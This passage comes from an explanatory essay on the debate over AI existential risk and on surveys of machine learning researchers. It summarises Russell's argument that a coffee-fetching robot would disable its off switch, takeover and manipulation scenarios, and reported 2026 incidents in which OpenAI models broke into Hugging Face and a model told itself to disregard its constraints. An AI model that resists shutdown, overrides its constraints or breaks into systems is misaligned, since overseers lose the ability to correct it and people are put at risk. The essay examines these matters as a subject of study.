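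Etzioni gave a friendly response, in which he apologised for having quoted an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. On the remaining disagreements he wrote that "time will tell". So far only the survey's first answer, that a machine meeting Bostrom's definition would exist within ten years, can be checked. None of the 80 respondents chose it, and they were right, since no such machine existed when the ten years ended in March 2026.

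### Would a machine want to take over?

Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, thought an AI catastrophe was possible but that "we would have to be very stupid to let that happen", according to City AM's *Phew! Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat*. In 2019, he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because the two went together in our own evolution. Intelligence by itself "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". Orangutans are highly intelligent, yet they live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so they have no survival instinct unless someone gives them one.

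LeCun posted the article online, and Russell, Yoshua Bengio and others joined a discussion preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell answered with the example of a robot whose only reward, worth 1, comes from fetching coffee. There is a small chance *p* that a person nearby will switch the robot off first, but the robot can press a button that disables the person. Its expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. Pressing the button is therefore better however small *p* is, even though nobody gave the robot an instinct for survival or a desire for power.

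LeCun replied that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only to a fantasy world. He gave five reasons:

- once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself
- only an "unbelievably stupid" designer would give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards
- designers could add new terms to the goal if the machine misbehaved
- even a superintelligent machine would be open to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person
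- a second machine built only to stop the first would win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones

The safeguards could give the coffee robot a penalty *h* for pressing the button. It would then leave the button alone whenever *h* is larger than *p*, its chance of being switched off. If that chance is 1%, a penalty of 0.02 is enough. But the penalty covers only the button, and the robot might instead lock the door or hide. Zador suggested that an omnipotent robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent. Richard Mallah, another participant, added that there are too many exceptions to write into a goal one by one, and that companies have strong reasons to sell their machines before solving this problem.

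Zador also pointed out that if people would probably retaliate, attacking them is a poor way for the robot to make sure it fetches the coffee. If pressing the button brings a chance *q* that other people destroy the robot before it finishes, it should press only if *q* is smaller than *p*. This is reassuring about weak machines, but the protection disappears if a machine becomes so capable that people can no longer retaliate.

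The argument then turned to Facebook. LeCun said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as proof of his point, because a company full of clever engineers had put the wrong goal into a system used by billions of people. LeCun could fairly have answered that they had noticed the mistake and corrected it. Their real disagreement was about whether people will still be able to correct such mistakes when machines are more capable than humans. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was unwilling to take even that small a risk with human survival.

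LeCun's confidence in designers has been harder to share since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In September, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had instructed itself to "disregard its normal constraints", according to Scripps News. OpenAI's engineers are competent, yet they evidently built powerful systems with inadequate safeguards. But OpenAI was able to pause training afterwards, which fits LeCun's expectation that people will find mistakes and fix them. Neither incident is evidence that the models were trying to survive.

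### Can a clever machine have a foolish goal?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought the usual stories about AI made no sense as descriptions of a working program. In a passage Russell quotes, Brooks denied that a program could be clever enough to undermine human society in pursuit of a goal people had set for it, yet not understand the problems it was causing them.

Russell agreed that such a program might well understand the problems it was causing, but denied that it would therefore stop. If the problems affect something that its goal leaves out, the program has no reason to treat them as problems. For example, he said a self-driving car will not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 just because it has become a better driver. The unreleased OpenAI model is also some evidence against Brooks's view. It instructed itself to disregard its constraints, so it must have represented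 them in some form, yet it did not obey them.

Another objection to the stories was that intelligence cannot be measured on one scale. Ernest Davis had raised it against Bostrom, and Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, concluded from it that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because people allow it. This rebuts Kelly's strong conclusion, but it does not answer the weaker worry that a machine might be brilliant at mathematics and remain poor at the skills it would need to take over.

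### Were the worriers ignorant of the technology?

Etzioni compared people like Musk and Hawking to weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms because they feared what they did not understand. He also complained that pessimists overlook benefits such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, made a similar complaint about Musk.

Russell pointed out that Turing, Good and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had also raised concerns, and they all knew computing well. He added that engineers can study nuclear meltdowns without opposing electricity, and that accidents can destroy the benefits of a technology. From 1991 to 2010, the world added about a tenth as much net nuclear capacity each year as it had just before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Accidents were probably not the only reason for the decline, but the example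 shows why someone who wants the benefits of AI might also worry about its dangers.

The psychologist Steven Pinker trusted the "culture of safety in advanced societies" to deal with any serious risk from AI. Russell replied that such a culture consists of people pointing out what could go wrong, which Pinker was discouraging. Of all the objections, the accusation that worried people were ignorant about AI has held up worst, because leading AI researchers signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

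### Does the fear distract from present harms?

Ng believed that fear of "evil killer AI" was already leading policymakers to spend resources on a nonexistent threat when they should have been preparing for job losses. LeCun and Zador thought that Terminator stories distracted people from autonomous weapons and economic disruption.

The complaint about money was weak at the time, because private donors, mainly Musk, had paid for the first large round of safety grants. It is harder to measure whether concern about future AI drew attention away from present problems. Russell answered that the present and future problems have a common cause. He regarded social media programs that manipulate people to get more clicks as an early case of a machine pursuing a badly chosen goal. He also thought that household robots and self-driving cars would need to learn human values long before anyone built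 a superintelligence. His answer covers some present harms but not all, since research on machines' goals would do little for a translator who has lost her job to AI.

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. Each expert also chose the three risks that worried them most over the next five years.

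| Risk | Share of experts who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 21.6% |

If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received 3/24, or 12.5%. The most common concern received only about twice that, so none dominated. The top five include both familiar problems and newer ones.

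The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took sensible precautions. They gave 12% each for dangerous capabilities and environmental harm, and 11% for inequality and unemployment. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, so these figures are weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

If fear of extinction had crowded out other concerns, we would expect the experts' answers to be much more concentrated. The study is therefore evidence against the strongest version of the objection. But it measured the worries of specialists, not the attention of politicians or the public. The question about top concerns also covered only the next five years, so someone who expected human extinction in 2040 could have given the same answers as someone who thought it impossible.

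### Between the two sides

In 2015, Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, who had both been on the AAAI panel, took a middle position in *Rise of Concerns about AI*, an article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. They doubted that machines could set off an intelligence explosion by improving themselves, because this would conflict with what computer scientists know about the limits of computation. They still wanted researchers to study loss of control, even if the risk was very small and far in the future. But they thought nearer problems deserved more effort, such as programming errors, cyberattacks and systems that follow instructions too literally (Russell's problem on a smaller scale).

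Also in 2015, the blogger Scott Alexander responded to claims that serious AI researchers were not worried. His post *AI Researchers on AI Risk* listed some who were, including Russell, McAllester, Shane Legg and Richard Sutton. The list showed that concerned experts existed, but not how common they were. Alexander also observed that sceptics and worriers wanted nearly the same thing. Both thought that nobody should panic or ban research, and both accepted that a few bright people might start looking at the problem. They differed mainly in which point they stressed. Ng fits this description, since he tolerated committees that he did not have to join. The agreement has since broken down, because some worried people now want a ban.

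### How would a program kill anyone?

In his 2014 talk, Lanier raised an objection that sceptics still use. He imagined cheap drones that can find and kill a person, and thought it would not matter whether terrorists or an AI sent them, because the danger comes from the drones. He called the part of a system that acts on the physical world the *actuator*, and argued that people should control dangerous actuators instead of worrying about the software behind them.

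The sceptics interviewed by Scripps News in September 2026 made similar arguments about particular weapons. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, compared making a virus to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole. The temperature, the order of the steps and the surroundings all have to be right. He also said that designs for chemical weapons are freely available online, yet such weapons are rare because laws and controls on materials work well. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute pointed out that nuclear facilities are cut off from the public internet. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, had to be carried in on a USB drive.

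Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development, replied that a machine could get people to carry out physical tasks for it. Scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run, so a much more intelligent system might trick one of them into making and releasing a virus. Khlaaf's example gives this some support, since software reached Iran's isolated facilities on a USB drive. Larsen's reply also exposes a weakness in Lanier's argument, because a machine that can persuade people does not need an actuator of its own.

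Even so, Larsen's scenario assumes a machine far more capable than any that exists, and a laboratory in which nobody notices what is going on. Nate Soares of MIRI suggested that an AI might instead rely on robots that build factories and more robots. But AI researchers have tended to expect too much too soon from robotics, and Musk has repeatedly missed his own deadlines for selling a humanoid robot. The attacks that OpenAI's systems carried out in 2026 were on other computers. They are good evidence that AI can get past software safeguards, but much weaker evidence about whether it could get past the physical obstacles that Xing and Khlaaf describe.

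## What have large surveys of machine learning researchers found since 2016?

Sceptics and worriers both claimed support from AI researchers, but early polls could not show which side had more. Most respondents to Müller and Bostrom's poll had attended conferences on general AI or its philosophy, and Etzioni had not asked about danger. In May 2016, Katja Grace and her colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

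AI Impacts has since repeated the survey three times. In the latest round, answered in December 2024, the median researcher put the chance of extinction or a similar loss of human power at 10%, though the question differed from the one asked in 2016. Researchers' answers depend heavily on wording, and by 2024 nine out of ten people invited did not reply.

### The 2016 survey

Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published papers at the 2015 NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML conferences, and 352 (21%) responded. The invitation did not mention the subject, the questionnaire took about 12 minutes, and respondents were paid, so even people with no interest in the future of AI had some reason to take part.

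The survey defined HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is much stricter than Müller and Bostrom's definition, which a machine would meet by doing most jobs as well as a typical employee. The same machine would fail the 2016 definition if people were still better or cheaper at even one task.

Each respondent gave three estimates of when HLMI would arrive. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve of probability over time to each person's estimates, then averaged the curves. The average reached 10% after nine years and 50% after 45 years, in 2061. Such an average can hide wide disagreement. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2061 at 5%, 50% and 95%, their average is 50%, although only one of them gave that estimate.

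Forecasts differed most by region. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 30 years, while those who took theirs in North America expected it in 74. Both groups expected machines to take over truck driving in ten or eleven years, but the Asian group expected the automation of shop sales staff in ten years and the North American group in twenty. Neither citations nor seniority predicted when a researcher expected HLMI.

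Some answers are hard to reconcile. The North American group expected automating the job of an AI researcher to take about 124 years, fifty years longer than building machines that could do every task better than people. They may have thought their own work unusually hard to automate, but it is, by definition, one of the tasks those machines could do.

On the question about consequences, respondents divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity. The median respondent was hopeful overall, giving 20% to "extremely good" and 25% to "good", compared with 10% to "bad" and 5% to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

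Few respondents expected a sudden intelligence explosion. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%. The median for a burst of technological progress in the same two years was higher, at 20%. People can fear AI without expecting an intelligence explosion, since a machine that improved slowly could still have the wrong goals.

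Of the respondents, 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing the risks of AI, and 12% wanted less. Respondents also read Russell's argument about machines with incomplete objectives. About 70% thought the problem it described was at least moderately important, but 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in AI.

These answers are consistent, because a researcher can accept that a problem is real and still think, as Ng did, that nobody can make much progress on it yet. But the answers show that Russell had persuaded more of his colleagues that the problem existed than that they should work on it.

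### How the later surveys compare

A partly overlapping team ran the next large survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). They contacted 2,652 authors in late 2019 and received 524 responses. A technical error had removed some questions from part of the survey, so they sent a corrected version in March 2020. After excluding people who skipped the forecasting questions or gave unusable answers, they based their forecasts on 296 responses.

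AI Impacts ran the other three later surveys. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to those of 2022 and 2016. The results of the 2024 round appeared only in September 2026, more than 18 months after respondents answered. The fullest press summary is Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article that also gives the forecast dates for HLMI from the earlier AI Impacts rounds.

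In the table, "long-run value" means the question about the effects of HLMI, and "extinction" means the newer question about extinction or a similar loss of power.

| Answered in | Authors invited from | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by | Median answer on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 conferences | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% (long-run value) |
| 2019 | 2 conferences | 524, of whom 296 gave usable forecasts | 20% | 2060 | 2% (long-run value) |
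| 2022 | 2 conferences | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 5% (both questions) |
| 2023 | 6 venues | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% (both questions) |
| 2024 | 6 venues | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 10% (extinction) |

The expected date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 17 years earlier by 2024. The wait that researchers expected fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024.

The 2019 row uses an easier milestone. Zhang and colleagues asked their new respondents when machines would perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. An easier milestone should come sooner, so a nearly unchanged date may mean that researchers had come to expect slightly slower progress.

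A small follow-up in the same study fits this reading. Zhang and colleagues wrote again to all 352 people who had answered in 2016, and could match 49 people's answers across the two surveys. On the original definition, this group's date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant and may be chance, but there is no sign that three years of rapid progress had made these people expect HLMI sooner. This is odd, because the larger 2019 sample expected some narrower achievements much earlier than researchers had in 2016. Its date for a bestselling novel written by AI, for example, was 25 years earlier.

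The easier definition may also help explain the low 2% for an "extremely bad" outcome, because a machine that beats the median worker at most tasks is less frightening than one that beats everyone at everything. But some of the 373 people who answered this question were in the follow-up group, which had the stricter definition, and nobody has tested whether the definition made the difference.

The jump between 2022 and 2023 has more than one possible cause. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, in November 2022. Grace and colleagues also invited researchers from six venues instead of two, so some of the change could come from asking different people. The 2024 survey also drew on six venues, and the date still moved five years earlier, which suggests that researchers really were changing their minds.

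### Two questions about catastrophe

The 5% figure from 2016 and the 10% figure from 2024 are answers to different questions, so they do not show that fear of extinction doubled in eight years.

Respondents to the older question, about the long-run value of HLMI, must assume that HLMI will exist, even if they think it may never be built.

AI Impacts added the newer question in 2022. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard University, reprints the wording. Respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They do not assume HLMI for this question, and their estimates include futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them. The question therefore comes close to existential risk in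 Bostrom's sense, and a 10% answer covers both extinction and this kind of disempowerment.

A person could consistently give different answers to the two questions. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that HLMI will ever exist, and a 10% chance that it would be extremely bad if it did, her total risk from HLMI is

0.8 × 10% = 8%.

On the older question, the median answer was 5% in 2016, 2% in 2019, and 5% again in 2022 and 2023. By that measure, the typical researcher was no more worried in 2023 than in 2016, although the expected date of HLMI had moved 14 years earlier. An earlier date leaves less time to prepare, but researchers may expect HLMI sooner without changing their view of what it would do.

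The doubling from 5% to 10% took place on the newer question, between 2023 and 2024. Over the same year the mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. A few very high answers can pull a mean far above the median. If five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median is 5%, but the mean is

(0 + 1 + 5 + 10 + 60) / 5 = 15.2%.

If the most worried of them lowered her answer from 60% to 20%, the mean would fall to 7.2%, but the median would stay at 5%. The median better reflects what a typical researcher thinks, while the mean gives full weight to the minority who are very worried.

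The median has its own weakness. When people answer in round numbers, it can change a lot even if only a few of them change their answers. Few people who think the risk is between 5% and 10% will write 7%. Suppose 52 of 100 researchers answer 5% or less, 48 answer 10% or more, and many choose exactly 5% or 10%. The median is 5%, but if four people move from 5% to 10%, it doubles to 10%.

Something like this probably happened in 2024. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of the newer question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least a 10% chance. In 2023 the share had been between 38% and 51%, depending on the question. With a random sample of that size, the margin of error on the 51% is

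1.96 × √(0.51 × 0.49 / 1,489) ≈ 0.025,

or two and a half percentage points either way. A slightly different group of respondents could easily have left the share below half, and the combined median below 10%. The figures suggest a modest rise in concern, not a field that became twice as afraid in 14 months.

### Hope, worry and disagreement

Researchers' answers differ far more from one another than the typical answer changed from year to year. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents in December 2024 put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. He argued that outsiders can usually trust experts who agree, but that these experts can't agree on anything. The survey does not justify treating 10% as a measured quantity like the failure rate of an aircraft engine.

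A reader of Hanania's newsletter replied that policy should be much the same whether the chance of extinction is 2% or 17%, since either is far too high. This is a good reply to people in the middle of the range, but not to those who put the risk near zero and would therefore consider expensive precautions a waste.

Another reader made a point that affects what the answers mean. Some researchers may give a low figure because they expect governments to act. Suppose that a researcher thinks unrestricted AI development has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, but also thinks there is a 75% chance that regulation will remove the danger. She should answer

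0.25 × 20% = 5%.

The surveys do not separate people who think AI is safe from people who think others will make it safe, so quoting her 5% as a reason not to regulate would be a mistake.

Many respondents were both hopeful and worried. In 2023, 68% thought that good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but AI Impacts points out that nearly half of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Most of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. Participants at the Winter Intelligence conference answered similarly in 2011.

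Researchers also disagree about how fast AI should develop, despite their concern about it. Portfolio reports that in 2024, 34% of respondents said a faster global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, while 29% chose the current pace and 34% a slower one. Support for a "much slower" pace had grown from 5% to 9%. Respondents agreed far more about research, with 72% wanting more work on AI safety, up from 48% in 2016.

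When respondents rated dangers over the next thirty years, they worried most about harms that people cause with AI.

| Danger | Share who called for substantial or extreme concern, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Easier spread of false information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 77% |
| Powerful AI with badly chosen goals | 46% |
| AI that causes a catastrophe | 43% |

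Between 69% and 72% felt the same about dangerous groups obtaining tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian governments controlling their populations, and growing inequality. The thirty-year limit may partly explain the contrast with the 10% median. Deepfakes are also much easier to imagine than a machine takeover, because they are already common and no takeover has happened.

Machine learning researchers may not know anything special about extinction. Grace and colleagues raised a similar doubt about forecasts of progress in 2016, citing a long study in which political experts predicted events less well than crude statistical extrapolations did. They were more hopeful about forecasts of technology, because progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been fairly regular, and because combining many people's forecasts usually improves on one person's. Those reasons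 apply to dates and milestones, but human extinction has no such regular trend, and averaging guesses can't remove an error that most of the guessers share.

### How much difference does wording make?

The clearest framing effect in these surveys concerns timing. In 2016 most respondents forecast when HLMI would arrive, but some instead forecast when "full automation of labor" would. Grace and colleagues defined this as the point at which machines could be built to do any job better and more cheaply than people. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can do every job. Full automation should therefore be possible no later than HLMI, but researchers have placed it more than half a century later in every AI Impacts survey.

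| Answered in | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in definitions and wording may contribute. "Every task" may sound abstract, while "all occupations" may make people think of particular jobs, such as priest or footballer, and of customers who would refuse a machine. The instructions should have prevented some of this, because respondents were asked to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what people would adopt, according to the 2023 definition of HLMI that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes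 in *AI Impacts Survey*.

The gap between 2042 and 2098 is larger than any change between surveys, so readers can learn very little from the surveys about when human-level AI will arrive. Surveys that use the same wording can still reveal a trend, and both dates have moved earlier since 2022.

The form of the answer has a smaller effect, which also appeared in the milestone forecasts. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues found that people who named the year for a given probability of HLMI gave waits 57% shorter than people who estimated the probability for a given year. A 40-year forecast from the second group would correspond to about 17 years from the first. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues used both and averaged the results.

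Wording affects the answers about extinction too. One version of the newer question limits the cause to people's inability to control advanced AI. The general version covers any catastrophe caused by AI advances, including these, so the narrower version should receive the same probability or a lower one. But its median answer in 2023 was 10%, twice that of the general version. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual was inconsistent. The most likely explanation is that mentioning loss of control helps respondents picture how a catastrophe would happen, and that people tend to find an event more probable when they can picture it.

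Critics have cited this sort of effect as a reason to doubt the surveys as a whole. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that asking researchers for the probability of extinction itself promotes the idea of AI as an existential threat. On this view, a researcher who had never considered the question might answer 5% because 0% seems overconfident and 50% seems far too high.

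Another complaint is that only some respondents saw any one version of the question. In 2023, for example, 1,321 of the 2,778 participants answered the general version, so it is misleading to present its median as the answer of all 2,778.

Katja Grace replied to critics of the surveys in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. She explained that everyone who completed the survey was asked about the risk twice, once in a question about long-run value and once in one of three versions of a question about extinction. In 2023 the median answer was 5% on three of these four questions and 10% on the other. One version covered only the next hundred years, but a person who gives 5% for a century should give at least 5% for all time. Grace concluded that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similar, however the question is put.

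This answers the complaint about numbers well, because the result does not depend on one small group. It only partly answers the complaint about framing, because all four questions mention extinction and ask for a probability, so they cannot show what researchers would say unprompted.

Portfolio describes a separate survey that comes closer to such a test. Its organisers asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, in an open question, what worried them most, and only 3% named existential risk. That figure fits the view that few researchers spend much time thinking about extinction, but it does not contradict the AI Impacts medians, because a person can give a disaster a 5% chance and still worry more about something that is already happening.

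Whether people answer in percentages or odds might matter most of all. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public, people who answered in odds gave far lower estimates of extinction risk than those who answered in percentages. AI Impacts could run the same experiment on researchers by asking half for a percentage and half for odds. If the two groups gave similar answers, the 5% and 10% medians would be much more convincing.

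### Who answered, and who did not?

The response rate has fallen with each survey, from 21% in 2016 to 10% in 2024. For the latest survey, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. It removed 472 replies, nearly a quarter, from people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the latest survey as the largest of AI researchers at the time, although it also lists 2,778 respondents for 2023.

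A response rate of 10% leaves plenty of room for non-response bias, because worried researchers may be more willing than others to answer such a survey, or less willing. Let *c* be the true share of researchers who give at least a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment, and suppose that these people are *k* times as likely to respond as everyone else. Their share of the respondents will be

*k* × *c* / (*k* × *c* + 1 − *c*).

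The observed share in 2024 was 51%. Solving for *c* gives the true share under different assumptions.

| How likely worried researchers are to respond, compared with others | True share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 68% |
| Equally likely | 51% |
| Twice as likely | 34% |
| Three times as likely | 26% |

Non-response bias could easily change the headline finding that half of researchers see at least a 10% risk, but only a very strong bias would make such researchers rare. Even if they were three times as likely to respond as other researchers, they would still be a quarter of the field.

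The direction of any bias is also uncertain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. These researchers would probably give early dates for HLMI, but their views on catastrophe are harder to guess. They might expect great benefits, or they might fear powerful machines because they expect to build them.

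The survey teams looked for bias by comparing respondents with people who had not answered. In 2016 Grace and colleagues collected public information on a random sample of 399 non-respondents, and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues found that respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities and had a lower h-index. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of her papers have each received at least 20 citations.

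The 2019 survey therefore under-represented the most successful researchers, but this probably had little effect on the dates, because in 2016 researchers with many citations gave much the same dates as the rest. They may not agree with the rest about extinction, since in Müller and Bostrom's survey the most cited authors gave a lower probability of existential catastrophe than the people from the conferences.

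Grace and colleagues report that most groups responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates, and Grace's replies of October 2025 also rely on this comparison. It is reassuring about traits that can be looked up, such as where someone works. But it would not reveal a difference in attitude between two people of the same age, country and citation count, one of whom deletes the invitation because he finds the subject silly. Grace and colleagues acknowledged this limit in 2016, writing that they could not rule out bias from variables they had not measured.

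How a survey finds its participants matters a great deal. The organisers of the Harvard event adapted the AI Impacts question for people who had come to a public discussion of existential risk from AI. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The Harvard question was also asked more than two years later, in a different format, and included the word "unimpeded", so self-selection does not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap suggests how high the AI Impacts figures might have been if the surveys had mainly attracted people who were already worried.

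The dates have some independent support. Grace and colleagues compared their results with a 2017 survey in which Toby Walsh asked a wider range of experts an almost identical question about HLMI. The median date was 2061 among his AI experts and 2065 among his roboticists, compared with 2057 among the machine learning researchers on the same measure. Walsh's respondents did not confirm the extinction figures, however, and Grace and colleagues noted that groups of experts might agree about timing but differ about other things.

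The surveys also include few people from the companies that build the most advanced systems. According to Portfolio, the team that ran the survey thinks these companies' researchers were probably under-represented in 2024, because the companies publish less and less at the six venues used to find participants. This was a smaller problem in 2016, since Google, Facebook and others published much of their best work at NIPS and ICML.

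The missing researchers know the most about the newest systems, and they probably expect faster progress than university researchers do. Portfolio notes that the median member of another panel of experts expects much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do. It is less clear whether people at those laboratories are more worried. More than a thousand of them signed "Pacing the Frontier". But people who think AI is likely to kill everyone may avoid such jobs, and employees have a financial reason to believe their work is safe.

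No survey of similar size has measured researchers' views since the events of 2026. The news site Cybernews ran a much smaller one online that October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the survey, gives answers from 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Nearly 40% wanted developers of the most advanced systems to slow down. Even with a perfectly random sample of this size, the 30% figure would have a margin of error of about nine points either way. "A major risk" could also mean much less than extinction.

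## Did progress in machine learning cause the concern?

More AI researchers became concerned about extinction in the years when neural networks learned to label photographs and play Go. This progress was probably one cause, since several leading researchers have said it changed their minds. But it can't be the only one, because in 2008, four years before AlexNet, the Oxford participants already gave AI a 5% chance of ending humanity by 2100.

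At least three other explanations are possible. Researchers may have come across the arguments in books and at meetings. Donors and organisers may have made the subject respectable. Or few people may have changed their minds, and later surveys may have reached different people.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Researchers saw faster progress | The same people grow more worried after striking results, starting with those who work closest to them |
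| Researchers met the arguments | People who hear the arguments grow more worried than similar people who don't, even when AI stands still |
| Donors and organisers made the subject respectable | Public statements change more than anonymous answers |
| Surveys reached different people | Averages change although few individuals do |

More than one of these may be true.

### What Selman saw

Bart Selman had co-chaired the AAAI panel of 2008–09, so he was well placed to judge the change of opinion he described in Puerto Rico. He attributed it mainly to progress in machine perception. At the time of the panel, according to his slides, warnings came from outside AI, and researchers thought them too alarmist. His example of how little machines could perceive before was Stanley, a self-driving car from 2005 that he described as driving around "blind".

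Selman also mentioned that the success of deep learning was unexpected. Many researchers had given up on neural networks, and those who had been wrong about them had good reason to be less sure that human-level AI was far away. Google, Facebook and Baidu were also investing in the field on an unprecedented scale.

This is Selman's impression of his colleagues, without a count to support it. It is also mostly about timing. He said that more researchers now saw human-level AI approaching, which is different from believing that it might kill everyone.

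The 2016 survey supports part of his account, since 67% of respondents thought progress had sped up during their careers. Grace and colleagues did not ask whether this had made anyone more worried. After several years of rapid progress, many respondents still doubted the argument for an intelligence explosion, as the AAAI panel had. Half gave it no more than a 40% chance of being broadly correct, and only 29% gave it more than 60%.

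### Two researchers who changed their minds

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, said in 2023 that they had changed their minds about the danger.

Bengio says in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he had been interested in catastrophic AI risk for about a decade. He also read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Russell's 2019 book on keeping control of AI. He recalls in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he understood Russell's reasoning but still believed AI research was on a good course. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and would probably differ so much from current systems that nobody could yet design safety measures for it. This was close to Ng's position. Bengio was glad that some people studied safety, which may be all he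 meant by signing the open letter of 2015.

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its mistakes, and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed, and he concluded that the best systems had largely mastered language. GPT-4 was noticeably better at reasoning, though its makers had probably just used more computing power and more or better data. This weakened his assumption that human-level AI would need quite different methods. He cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. Counting from 2023, that range ends in 2043, while researchers surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2047.

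He read more about AI safety only after that, and he concluded that nobody knew how to make such a system controllable. Russell's argument alone had not changed his mind. Progress persuaded him that the problem was near, but he still relied on the arguments to see why a very capable machine might be hard to control.

Bengio also suggests a psychological reason for the delay: researchers want to believe their work does good, so they look for reassurance when someone suggests it might be destructive. Time reports that he needed all winter and much of the spring to begin to adjust.

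Hinton's change was more sudden. According to the New Statesman, he had believed that machine intelligence could not surpass a brain shaped by millions of years of evolution. In The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, he admits that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat". PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny, shocked him. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people.

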